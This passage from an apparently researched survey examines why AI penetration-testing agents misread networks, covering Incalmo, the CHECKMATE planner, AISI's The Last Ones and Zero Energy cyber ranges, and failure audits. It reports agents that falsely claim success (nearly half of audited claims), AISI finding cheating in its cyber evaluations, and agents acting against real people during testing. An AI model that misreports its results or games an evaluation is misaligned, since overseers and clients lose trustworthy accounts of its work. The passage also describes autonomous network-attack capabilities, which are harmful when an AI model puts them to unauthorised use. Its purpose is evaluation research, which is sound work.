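The structured interface also succeeded at a simpler task in all four runs when the researchers made the network drop data and cut off some of its machines. The raw shell succeeded in none. The agent with the shell had to choose each command by reading the disturbed network, while the structured interface did not depend on those readings. However, the structured interface also checked its own changes and could undo them, and more engineering had gone into it. Bracciale and colleagues acknowledge that their small pilot cannot separate the effects of these differences.

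### Whether the models already knew enough

Incalmo's results show that a suitable interface helps, but they don't show that the models already had the knowledge they needed. The program that moves between machines chooses the exploit, so the model needs no knowledge of a server's weakness or how to exploit it.

Anthropic compared runs of Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the Equifax copy with and without the Incalmo toolkit. With only a shell, the model searched its own computer for passwords, then stopped without scanning the target network, on the grounds that its environment was too restricted. With Incalmo, it took the data from all 48 databases. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 3.5 could reason about strategy when the toolkit handled the details, but lacked the technical knowledge to do without it. The toolkit therefore made up for missing knowledge as well as for an awkward interface.

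The later Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the weakness in the web server from a scan and wrote a working exploit without help, but it obtained data in only two of five attempts. On five of the nine networks in Anthropic's tests, it couldn't make meaningful progress without the toolkit. Knowing one famous weakness was evidently not enough, though it is unclear from Anthropic's comparison whether the model lacked other knowledge on those five networks or failed to use what it had.

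Newer models need the toolkit less. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 ordinary attack tools and one hour on each of eight MHBench networks. The model captured 67 of 164 flags, including every flag in the four small and medium-sized networks. The eight networks are not the same set as the 40 in the Incalmo test, and some are much smaller, so the scores can't be compared directly. But the result rules out the claim that a model needs a special interface to attack several machines in sequence.

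### A planner with explicit states

CHECKMATE, the system that Wang and colleagues built, goes further than Incalmo and takes most of the planning away from the language model. It uses classical planning, an older branch of AI that describes the world as a set of statements, such as "this server runs ActiveMQ" (a program that passes messages between applications). Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can choose it, and effects, which hold afterwards. If *S* is the current set of statements, the planner can choose action *a* when

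pre(*a*) ⊆ *S*,

and afterwards *S* becomes *S* ∪ eff(*a*). A scan that identifies a program thus makes available every action that has this program as a precondition.

Ordinary classical planning requires the effects of each action in advance, but nobody knows what a scan will find. CHECKMATE leaves such effects open and fills them in during the test:

1. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. If there is none yet, it lists the actions that are possible now.
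2. A language model chooses one of them.
3. An agent carries it out, using a prepared command structure into which the planner has put details such as the address.
4. Fixed rules or a language model translate the output into new statements, and the cycle starts again.

Wang and colleagues tested CHECKMATE on 120 applications from Vulhub, a public collection of deliberately vulnerable software. It gained an interactive session on the target in 88% of its attempts. Its success rate was more than 20% higher than that of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had beaten all the earlier systems in their tests. On 20 tasks that both could solve, CHECKMATE took an average of 7.75 minutes and cost $0.68, 54% less time and 53% less money than Claude Code. When the researchers ran each task three times, CHECKMATE succeeded every time, while Claude Code succeeded in all three runs on 75% of the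 tasks.

An old version of ActiveMQ shows where the savings came from. CHECKMATE scanned all ports (the numbered channels through which a machine offers services), confirmed the program's version, and ran an exploit that matched it. Claude Code needed 26 steps. Its usual scans failed because it ran them without administrator rights. It could have rerun them with those rights but instead wrote its own scanning programs, which covered the first 100 ports, then 1,000, then a list of common ones before reaching the right port. It also kept switching between lines of attack and never matched the version it had found to the most suitable exploit.

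A tidy record doesn't explain the whole difference. Wang and colleagues also tried giving Claude Code a structured file for its plan and, separately, a searchable library of specialist tools. Each made it more efficient, but CHECKMATE was still cheaper, faster and more consistent. But the Vulhub targets were single applications, so these results cannot show how the planner would perform on a network of many machines.

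Explicit statements can also be false. If the language model in step 4 mistook a reloaded login page for a successful login, as ARTEMIS did at the university, the planner would receive the statement that the password works and draw valid conclusions from it. The procedure that Wang and colleagues published never removes statements from *S*, so a false statement would remain, as would one that became false because an administrator repaired the server during the test.

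### How an interface brings back a closed world

The designer of an interface decides beforehand which differences between situations matter. A login tool, for example, could check whether the returned page still contains a login form and report only "logged in" or "not logged in". Any model using the tool would then be unlikely to make ARTEMIS's mistake. But if the designer had assumed that code 200 means success, every model using the tool would make the mistake, and even a very capable one could not notice it, because it would never see the page.

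Let φ(*s*) be the interface's description of network state *s*. If φ(*s*₁) = φ(*s*₂), the agent has to treat the two states alike. Suppose they require different actions and that, when the agent sees this description, the state is *s*₁ with probability *p* and *s*₂ otherwise. The agent will then be wrong with probability at least min(*p*, 1 − *p*). The shifted numbers in the example from Zhao and colleagues lost information in the same way. The agent can avoid this error only if the interface also offers an action that distinguishes the two states.

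This is the closed-world assumption again, now made by the interface's designers. CHECKMATE's procedure is to report that a challenge is unsolvable when no listed actions remain and the system has not reached its goal. On Vulhub, where every target has a known weakness, such a report is a failure. On a live network, a client could take it as evidence that the server is secure, although it shows only that nothing on the list worked.

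Wang and colleagues describe penetration testing as open-ended and say that current systems either fix their skills and states in advance, which is "too restrictive", or rely on language models whose reasoning is hard to inspect and improve. They consider it unsolved which actions a tester needs and how to represent a target's state. CHECKMATE is a compromise between the two approaches. Its language model can add facts that nobody specified beforehand, but those facts must fit the kinds of statement the planner supports, including statements about applications, known vulnerabilities, web addresses, user names and passwords.

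The usual reply is that designers can extend an interface. They can add new kinds of precondition and effect to CHECKMATE, and they can give Incalmo new tasks or new programs for existing ones. Singer and colleagues tested this by replacing Incalmo's fixed programs with agents based on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system still succeeded in all three networks they tried when an agent handled only movement between machines, but it succeeded in none when agents handled all five tasks. An interface can therefore be partly open, but at least with that model, most of the work still had to go through fixed programs.

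Extending an interface also depends on somebody noticing what it lacks. Anthropic, whose researchers helped to develop Incalmo, acknowledged in its account of the early tests that some of the tools were designed with the test scenarios in mind, and that attacks on real networks would require new tools. Bracciale and colleagues similarly concede that their structured interface cannot express a configuration its designers did not foresee. They expect that an interface closer to the device may do better for tasks such as fine-tuning how a network routes traffic.

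Incalmo's three failures on MHBench show that mismatch can persist when the interface offers the right action. In those networks, the attacker had to scan from outside and again from a machine inside, because some servers were visible only from there. Singer and colleagues found that the system did not seem to account for how a scan's results depend on where it starts. The planner could have ordered the second scan, since the scan task in Anthropic's published run lets it choose the starting machine. It apparently treated servers missing from the first scan as nonexistent. The researchers suggest making the route finder account for firewalls and network segments, which would fix this particular error by adding one more distinction to the interface.

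On a live network, it also matters whether a server is in use, who depends on it and whether the client has agreed to a test of it. None of the kinds of statement that Wang and colleagues list for CHECKMATE records these facts. A designer could add statements for them, but no scan would reliably supply the answers, so somebody would have to enter them for each network and keep them up to date.

An interface could also give the model a short description and keep the raw output available for checking. With the login tool, the model could then open the page behind a reported success and see the form. This would preserve much of the saving in time and context, but the model would have to identify which reports to check. That would be difficult because a "logged in" message gives even less sign of a possible error than a 200 status code.

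## The view that stronger models close the gap

Knowing which results to doubt takes judgement, and a stronger model may have more of it. If so, semantic mismatch is temporary, and each generation of models will misread networks less often without needing a different method of learning or a purpose-built interface. The basic argument is older than most of the evidence for it, which comes from tests that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, ran during 2026.

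### The argument from pattern matching

General-purpose models turned out to be good at breaking into systems, even without special training in security. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) attributes this partly to the nature of the work, much of which is pattern matching. A tester notes a service's version number, looks it up in a catalogue of known weaknesses, fills in the options of a matching exploit, and compares the output with what a successful attack usually produces. Testers often choose a strategy the same way. One outdated login method may suggest that the whole network follows insecure practices from ten years ago, so the tester starts with attacks from that period.

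Such guesses work only if targets resemble one another, and company networks do. More than 90% of the companies in the Global Fortune 1000 use Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Websites differ more, although those built on the same framework tend to share weaknesses. Models have learned from security blogs and published puzzle solutions that describe attacks on all these systems step by step.

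Happe and Cito also argue that models cope well with an incomplete or outdated picture of a network. A failed attack can lock an account or crash a server, so that some of what the tester knew is no longer true. A rule-based tool keeps using the old facts until they are removed, and CHECKMATE's published procedure never removes them. A language model reads its notes together with the latest output and can disregard a line that no longer fits. Even a few invented facts do limited harm, because human testers try out guesses too. The training data of newer models also covers newer techniques, so part of the distribution shift should disappear with each release.

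Happe and Cito present all this as speculation. They draw on interviews with testers and on one author's 13 years in the job, and they infer their claim about outdated facts from how models work, without experimental evidence. A model can disregard an outdated note or keep relying on it.

Pattern matching also produces semantic mismatch. ARTEMIS, the agent in the university study, matched a pattern when it took "200 OK" to mean a successful login, which would have been correct on many servers. A model with more patterns will be right more often on typical networks. To close the gap, it also has to notice when a familiar pattern doesn't apply, and the argument from pattern matching gives no reason to expect that it will.

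Models were also unreliable in 2025. The security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model part of the Linux kernel's code and ran the same prompt 100 times. Eight runs found a serious, previously unknown flaw. At that rate, it takes 28 runs to have a 90% chance of finding the flaw at least once. Happe and Cito concluded that models were capable but unreliable. The clearest improvement in the 2026 tests was in reliability.

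### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a cyber range that imitates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* lists four subnets (separate sections of the network) and roughly twenty machines. The attacker must copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps in nine groups, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out how an unfamiliar program works. The original tests used a simple agent loop with the attack tools of Kali Linux, a version of Linux for penetration testing. The software condensed the record of a run when it grew too long.

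AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete it. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, each limited to 100 million tokens, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Performance was still rising when the runs reached the token limit, so some earlier failures may have come from stopping agents too soon.

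Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it understands industrial controls. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large, in either direction, could appear in about a quarter of comparisons.

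The broader trend is harder to attribute to luck. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed one of the ranges that spring, and dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the gains were not limited to one family of models. AISI also measures how long a security task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or growth of about 5.9 times a year.

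AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on security tasks as the leading closed models of 4 to 7 months earlier. So even if the newest models misread networks less, many agents in use will still have the weaknesses of older models for a while.

The Last Ones is only moderate evidence about semantic mismatch, because its builders planted the attack route. If a file on such a range contains a password, the builders probably meant the attacker to find it. An agent that treats anything odd as a clue will therefore often be right, but mostly because of how the range was built, not how real networks behave. AISI also noted that the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

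### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the two most important differences from The Last Ones, which are that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and that nobody deliberately planted a way in.

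*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the set-up from the institute's technical report. The network has three separate Active Directory systems, for the company's general business, its IT management and its research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines. Each model started on a Kali Linux machine that was connected to the network but had no account in it. The model was told only its goal, which was to take control of the research section's Windows machines by recovering the hash (a scrambled stored form) of the main administrator's password.

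| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in the test equipment, unrelated to the model, cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Still, OpenAI released Sol only in July, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of reliability. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

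Zero Energy is important for semantic mismatch because it had no intended solution, so a model could not succeed by working out what the puzzle's author had in mind. Nor could it have remembered a solution from its training data, a common worry with older benchmarks, because the models solved the range the first time AISI used it. They had to interpret the network's replies accurately enough for an attack to work.

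The way the models got in is even more telling. According to AISI's report, quoted by Zorz, they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and combined what they learned from different systems. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. An agent that designs an experiment allows for the possibility that its interpretation is wrong. Trying a made-up login would have been a very small experiment of this kind, and it would have exposed ARTEMIS's mistake.

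The Astra models also built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. This weakens the case for a special interface, because they could write missing actions themselves and so depended less on what a designer had foreseen. The older models in the Incalmo tests could not combine small ready-made actions into an attack.

A large improvement between the two generations also appears outside AISI's range. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

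### Which limits of the test concern mismatch

Some of AISI's many reasons for caution are unrelated to how well a model reads a network. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. A refusal stops an attack even when the model has misread nothing, so the safeguards affect who can use the skill more than whether the model has it. The range also lacked one of Windows's stronger protections, which worked badly on the simulated machines, and its software had no security updates from September 2026 or later. These gaps made the network easier to break into but hardly changed what its replies meant.

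The absence of a security team matters much more. Automatic protection was running, but nobody investigated or responded to alarms. On a defended network, staff might disable an account or disconnect a machine mid-attack. If a step then failed, the agent would have to work out whether its password had always been wrong, its command had a mistake, or somebody had noticed the attack. It never faced that problem on Zero Energy, where most changes to the network came from the agent's own actions.

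Because nobody responded to the models' actions, they could also experiment freely. Testing a false hypothesis used up time and tokens, but the models had plenty of both. On a defended network, each experiment might reveal the attacker, and on any live network it might disturb users. An agent that can make only a few attempts has to understand the network correctly much sooner.

A misconfigured router gave the models an unintended starting point by letting them forge connections that seemed to come from inside the range. They could then reach internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. They still had no passwords, but they could skip the stage of an attack at which an outsider knows least. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

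However, the router also counts slightly in the models' favour. Its designers meant it to keep outsiders away from the internal services, but it didn't. This is a case of what Raff and colleagues call shadow structure. An agent that relied on the usual behaviour of a well-designed network would have missed the opening. Nobody had told the models about it, so they must have found it by observing what the router actually did.

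Zero Energy was also unusually tidy, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old systems that accumulate in most organisations. Familiar signs are most likely to keep their usual meaning on standard Windows software that experts have set up according to recommended practice. The university network had web servers with odd login pages and outdated encryption, which give an agent more chances to make mistakes.

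The models also never had to decide which services people depended on, or whether the owner had agreed to the next step, because Zero Energy had no users and a single technical goal. AISI had turned off internet access, so the models could not act against real people and organisations, as agents had done during AISI's testing in July. A stronger model might make such decisions better, but Zero Energy did not test this.

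AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better scaffolding, larger budgets or human help could improve them. That is reasonable as a claim about how well the models can attack the Zero Energy network, but not about how well they can interpret networks in general. A messier network with people defending it could lead the same models into mistakes they had no occasion to make in Zero Energy.

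### Reaching the goal despite misreadings

Success on a range also leaves open how often a model misread something on the way. Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like The Last Ones, and the agent interprets the result of each step correctly 95% of the time. If any misreading ended the attack, the agent would succeed in

0.95³² ≈ 19%

of its runs. Now suppose that it notices nine out of ten misreadings and repeats the step. On each try, it reads the result correctly with a probability of 0.95, misreads it and notices with 0.045, and misreads it without noticing with 0.005. Since a mistake it notices only sends it back to the same step, its chance of getting past that step is

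0.95 / (0.95 + 0.005) ≈ 99.5%,

and its chance of completing all 32 steps is about 85%. The agent reads the network no better than before. Its successful runs still contain an average of one and a half misreadings each, but it recovers from them.

GPT-6.2 Astra had plenty of room to recover from mistakes, with a median run of 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, less than a third of the median cost. The model sometimes needed three times as much work on the same network, perhaps because some runs followed more false leads or took different routes.

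For an attacker, the difference hardly matters, because one working route is enough. The agent will also discover many of its errors along that route. For example, a password that it wrongly believes to be valid will fail when it tries to use it on the next machine. An authorised tester's client, however, wants to know about every serious weakness. If no later step in the test depends on a finding, such as the default password that ARTEMIS wrongly reported, the error may go unnoticed. An agent can also wrongly declare a server secure and still reach its goal through another one.

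Some misreadings cause harm that can't be undone. If an agent misjudges a test and crashes a service, it can correct its notes afterwards, but users have already lost the service. A model that needs several experiments to understand a server may therefore score perfectly on a cyber range and still be unsafe on a live network.

Models can also get high scores using methods that the evaluators did not want. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to examine how a model reached the goal as well as whether it did.

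To measure semantic mismatch directly, evaluators would have to compare the agent's interpretations in its trajectories with the true state of the network. This is easier on a range than on a live network, because the builders can inspect every machine. Runs this long can't practically be read in full, but evaluators could check a sample. If an agent misread 5% of results, 400 readings chosen at random would be enough to estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. AISI has released a tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and find the parts that deserve a closer look.

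## Do agents lack knowledge, or fail to apply it to the target?

Researchers have reviewed hundreds of failed trajectories by hand to find out why the agents failed. An agent may not have known the attack it needed, or it may have known the attack but failed to connect it to the target's particular machine, service and state, which researchers call grounding. It may also have done both and then lost track of its plan. More training or a good manual can supply missing knowledge, checks on the target improve grounding, and a written record of the state helps an agent that loses track. Which view of semantic mismatch is right therefore depends partly on how common each fault is.

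In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge separately from its use. They turned published CTF solutions into 1,996 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions without the options. GPT-4o got 87.8% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 50.7% of the open ones. Part of this drop comes from the format, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Five student players also fell from 63% to 33%. The comparison with Llama 3 is stronger evidence, because it did almost as well as GPT-4o on the multiple-choice questions (86.5%) but answered only 36.8% of the open ones correctly. The two models recognised about the same number of techniques, but GPT-4o was much better at working out which one a situation called for.

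An agent can also know an attack but try it on a network where it cannot work. In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) asked six older agents to intercept traffic between other machines, and none succeeded. Among other mistakes, the agents used the standard technique of sending forged address messages to redirect the traffic, although the machines had fixed address tables that such messages cannot change.

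### Causes of failure in 291 runs

In the most detailed count, Yu and colleagues confirmed 69 of the 132 successes that three systems claimed in 360 runs. PentestGPT advises a human, who carries out its commands. PentestAgent and EnIGMA, which was designed for CTF tasks, each work alone with a shell. Each system ran with GPT-4.1 and with GPT-5.1, three times on each of 20 targets. The agents received the target's address, the catalogue number of its weakness and a goal, such as reading a certain file. They did not have to find the weaknesses, which had been public for years.

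Yu and colleagues divided each task into four to nine milestones and gave credit for reaching them by any valid route. PentestGPT with GPT-5.1 succeeded in 25% of its runs and reached 56.5% of the milestones on average, so its failed runs reached about 42% on average. Most failures came in the middle of the work. Of the 291 failed runs, 114 (39%) stalled while confirming the vulnerable page or service and 102 (35%) while triggering the exploit. Another 46 never met a precondition such as logging in, 18 failed to find the target, and 11 failed to collect the final evidence.

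The annotators also marked which of nine causes appeared in each failed run, and the average was more than four per run. Four of the nine causes relate most directly to knowledge and grounding.

In 42.6% of the failed runs, the agent tied the weakness to the wrong page, component or precondition. EnIGMA, for example, attacked the registration page of a Drupal website in two consecutive runs, although the weakness was elsewhere. It had the right program but the wrong part of it, whereas in the Zabbix case the model had confused two programs.

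In 80.8% of cases, the agent failed to build a working procedure. PentestAgent had knowledge of a weakness in Confluence, a document-sharing program, that lets an attacker hide instructions in a web address. It sent its instructions to the right place but in the wrong form, and the server either returned nothing useful or redirected it to the login page.

In 56.4% of failed runs, the agent relied on commands, files or other resources that it did not have. PentestAgent, for example, once passed a server's reply to a program for reading structured data that was not installed on its own computer. The frequency of this problem depended heavily on the scaffold. It appeared in under 30% of failed runs with PentestGPT, where a human carried out the commands, and in 61 to 80% with the two autonomous systems.

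In 49.8%, the agent accepted weak evidence of success, as in the run where it treated a status code of 500 as a sign that its command had worked.

These percentages cover only failed runs, so they can fail to show an improvement when a better model fails less often. The table also shows how many of each model's 180 runs had each problem, calculated from the rates for the separate systems.

| Cause | Share of failed runs | Runs with GPT-4.1 | Runs with GPT-5.1 | Annotators' agreement (κ) |
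|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness tied to the wrong place | 42.6% | 72 | 52 | 0.90 |
| No working procedure | 80.8% | 126 | 109 | 0.59 |
| Missing tools or resources assumed | 56.4% | 93 | 71 | 0.57 |
| Weak evidence accepted | 49.8% | 82 | 63 | 0.64 |

The last column gives Cohen's kappa for two annotators who independently labelled a sample of 60 failed runs:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

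Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of runs on which the annotators agreed, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators agreed on 85% of runs about whether an agent had failed to build a working procedure. But this label was so common that they would have agreed on about 63% by chance, so kappa was only 0.59.

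Yu and colleagues conclude that agents mostly struggle to turn knowledge into a working attack and don't merely lack it. This conclusion is weakened by the labels for a missing procedure and missing tools, which are both very common but have the weakest agreement of the nine. The agent that attacked Confluence may have known the correct form and adapted it badly, or it may never have known it, and the label for a missing procedure covers both cases.

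### False reports of success

The systems' claims of success were false 48% of the time. Accepting weak evidence was more common than making a false claim. That label applies to 145 runs, and at least 82 of them did not end in a false claim.

Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain an error described in *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In one run, the model MiniMax M2.5 took replies with status code 200 as successes, even though the pages read "401 Unauthorized". To correct the same mistake at the university, ARTEMIS would have had to notice a login form, but MiniMax M2.5 had the refusal in plain words. It surely knew what "unauthorized" means and failed to use that knowledge when judging the result.

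The scaffold also affects how often an agent misjudges its success. In the runs that Yu and colleagues audited with GPT-5.1, this error appeared in 6.7% of PentestGPT's failures, 41.5% of PentestAgent's and 89.6% of EnIGMA's. PentestGPT had a human operator, but that person only ran the commands and returned the output, so the operator cannot explain its low rate. EnIGMA's high rate may be partly due to its design for CTF tasks, where scoring software rejects false answers and the agent has less need to judge its own success.

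Yu and colleagues recommend independently checking the raw output for the required evidence before the system accepts a claim. For example, if the goal is to read a certain file, the check looks for the file's contents. This is a good remedy when someone can specify the evidence beforehand, but in an open-ended test of a live network, nobody knows in advance which findings will need checking.

### Failures of planning and memory

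Deng and colleagues reached a different diagnosis in February 2026. They attributed 42% of 200 failed runs to capability gaps and 58% to problems with planning and keeping track of state. The runs came from five systems, 40 from each, on three benchmarks: 104 short web tasks from the XBOW collection, 13 practice machines, and the five-machine GOAD network. Two researchers classified the failures and settled disagreements by discussion.

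A failure counted as a capability gap if the agent described the right attack but lacked the tool or got the command wrong. It counted as a planning or state failure if the agent had already used its tools successfully but still failed. Some of these agents forgot passwords they had found (18% of all failures), and others committed to one line of attack too early (16%). The rest kept gathering information and never acted on it (12%), or completed single steps without combining them into an attack (12%).

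To check the first group of failures, Deng and colleagues gave PentestGPT the missing tool documentation, and its success on the web tasks rose from 27% to 38%. The most common type of failure depended on the benchmark. Capability gaps made up 68% of the failures on the short web tasks, while planning and state failures made up 79% on GOAD.

Deng and colleagues trace the planning failures to one missing ability. An agent can't tell whether a line of attack needs three more steps or thirty, so it doesn't know when to give up. Their new system, PentestGPT v2, estimates the difficulty of each line of attack as

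*D* = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*).

*H* is the estimated number of remaining steps, scaled from 0 to 1 relative to the other open lines. *E* is the strength of the evidence, from 0.3 for a guess to 1 for a password that works. *C* is the share of the model's context already in use, and *S* is the success rate of earlier attempts on the same line. The agent gathers more information if *D* is above 0.6 and attacks if it is below 0.3. In between, the language model decides. The system drops a line that still scores above 0.8 after three attempts.

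Suppose an agent has repeatedly failed to crack a stolen password, with *H* = 0.8, *E* = 0.4, *C* = 0.5 and *S* = 0.2 (invented values). Then *D* = 0.24 + 0.18 + 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.68, and the agent looks for something else to try.

On one practice machine, the original PentestGPT tried 47 times to crack a password hash. PentestGPT v2 gave up sooner and looked for other ways to log in. It found documentation explaining that the site's programming language can treat certain different hashes as the same number, which made cracking unnecessary. The agent needed a planner to stop the cracking attempts, documentation of this behavior, and the ability to recognize that it applied to this hash. The original failure is hard to attribute to the lack of only one of these.

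According to Deng and colleagues, adding difficulty estimates cut planning and state failures from 58% to 27%, while capability gaps stayed at 42%. These figures make sense as shares of the original number of failures. They can't be shares of the remaining failures, because 27 and 42 don't add up to 100. On this reading, roughly three in ten of the runs that originally failed would now have succeeded.

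A separate test with GPT-5.2 added the parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Web tasks solved | GOAD machines taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent with a shell | 54% | 2 of 5 |
| With better tools and documentation | 68% | 2 of 5 |
| With difficulty estimates and a search tree as well | 77% | 3 of 5 |
| With a separate memory as well | 85% | 4 of 5 |

The researchers introduced the difficulty estimates and the search tree at the same time, so the table doesn't separate their effects. A smaller test gives some idea of how much the estimates contributed. When difficulty no longer counted against a line of attack in choosing what to try next, the share of completed subtasks fell from 73.8% to 68.4%.

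The difficulty estimates don't help when the agent lacks knowledge, because a task that is merely unfamiliar gets the same high score as a hopeless one. One practice machine used a game protocol with no public documentation, and PentestGPT v2 dropped it after three failed attempts.

### Why the two counts do not line up

The 80.8% from one study and the 42% from the other don't contradict each other, because Yu and colleagues recorded every cause they found in a run, while Deng and colleagues gave each run a single type. They also used categories that divide the same events differently.

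| What happens in the run | Yu and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks the right attack but writes it incorrectly | Knowledge and grounding | Capability gap |
| The agent keeps repeating an attack that has failed | Planning and path control | Planning or state failure |
| The agent takes a login page for a successful login | Weak evidence accepted | No clear place; perhaps a capability gap, which includes errors in reading output |

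Deng and colleagues classified failures largely by whether better tools would fix them, while Yu and colleagues classified them by what had gone wrong. Neither scheme cleanly separates missing knowledge from failure to apply it. For example, an agent with a "capability gap" has usually described the correct attack, so it knows at least the general idea, but the same type also includes gaps in knowledge. Neither study has a separate category for semantic mismatch.

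The tasks differed as well. Yu and colleagues told their agents which weakness to exploit and mostly used single web applications, so the agents had little chance to lose track of a password when moving between machines. Deng and colleagues included a network where that could easily happen. The two studies also tested different programs that share the name PentestAgent.

Other researchers classify failures differently. Singer and colleagues separated irrelevant tasks from relevant ones that the agent carried out wrongly. *KryptoPilot* (2026) combines two of the explanations, attributing failures on hard cryptographic puzzles mainly to how agents acquire and apply outside knowledge, and less to limited reasoning.

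### When the agent must work out what a site allows

A business-logic flaw breaks no technical rule but lets users do something the site's owners did not intend. For example, an online shop may accept the same voucher twice, with every request correctly formed and every reply reporting success. Finding such a flaw requires knowledge of the particular site's rules.

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, found that tasks with such flaws were among those that agents consistently failed. They selected 30 tasks from the XBOW collection, whose creators have not published solutions, and solved them by hand to see where agents went wrong. Their own agents with GPT-5 solved 19 at least once, and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 also solved 19. The planning part of their most elaborate agent identified the right weakness in 23 tasks, and only four of those then failed in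 execution. Three of the four needed a web browser, which the agent did not have.

Recognising the weakness was therefore the main obstacle, whereas the agents in the audit by Yu and colleagues mostly failed after that step. The two results are consistent because the audited agents already knew which weakness to look for. In the tests by Bouchari and colleagues, agents given business-logic tasks searched for common technical flaws and didn't investigate how the site was supposed to work.

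Bouchari and colleagues suggest that the shared ceiling of 19 tasks reflects fundamental limits in how models reason about security. However, only three of the 30 tasks involved business logic. Deng and colleagues also ran PentestGPT v2 with Opus 4.5 on the full XBOW collection, and it solved 91% of the tasks in its best trial. They describe its nine failures as blind injections and complicated multi-stage attacks, not business-logic flaws. Better tools and planning apparently got the same model past at least part of that ceiling.

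AnonVul, Yang and colleagues' benchmark, is a much larger test, with 132 business-logic flaws from real software. One was in Graylog, a program for managing log files. Graylog allowed ordinary users to create access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, for their own accounts, but the flaw also let them create tokens for an administrator's account. The server gave the same successful reply in both cases, and the second was a breach only because an ordinary user had requested a token for an administrator. This is like the peer-to-peer traffic that one site allows and another bans, except that here the same reply can indicate permitted use or a breach on a single server.

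Each of six systems had one attempt at each flaw with the source code and one without. They succeeded in 14.6% of 1,584 attempts, and the best, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23.1%. Yang and colleagues assigned one main cause to each of the 1,353 failures:

- the agent didn't work out who should be unable to do what (34.6%);
- it got stuck, or lost the accounts or state it needed for a test (24.2%);
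- it pursued something else (22.3%);
- it misjudged its results (14.4%);
- it saw the decisive evidence but didn't use it (4.5%).

In one case, a user with read-only access could obtain an unpublished version of a program. Opus 4.8 recognized that this should not be possible. GPT-5.4 reported four other real defects but missed this one, so the benchmark counted its attempt as a failure. The scores therefore measure whether an agent finds one particular flaw, and a client might still have found GPT-5.4's report useful.

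More time and money made little difference. The main test allowed 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. Yang and colleagues retested ten flaws that no system had found, raising the limits to 60 minutes and $50 and adding newer models, but only 8 of 160 planned attempts succeeded.

In the most useful experiment on this question, the researchers restored the software's name and version, which AnonVul normally hides, for 20 of the flaws. The success rate rose from 21.3% to 40.8%. For one program, Copyparty, successes rose from 2 of 12 attempts to all 12. The name contained no information about the flaw itself, so the models must already have had useful knowledge that they could not connect to the software without its name.

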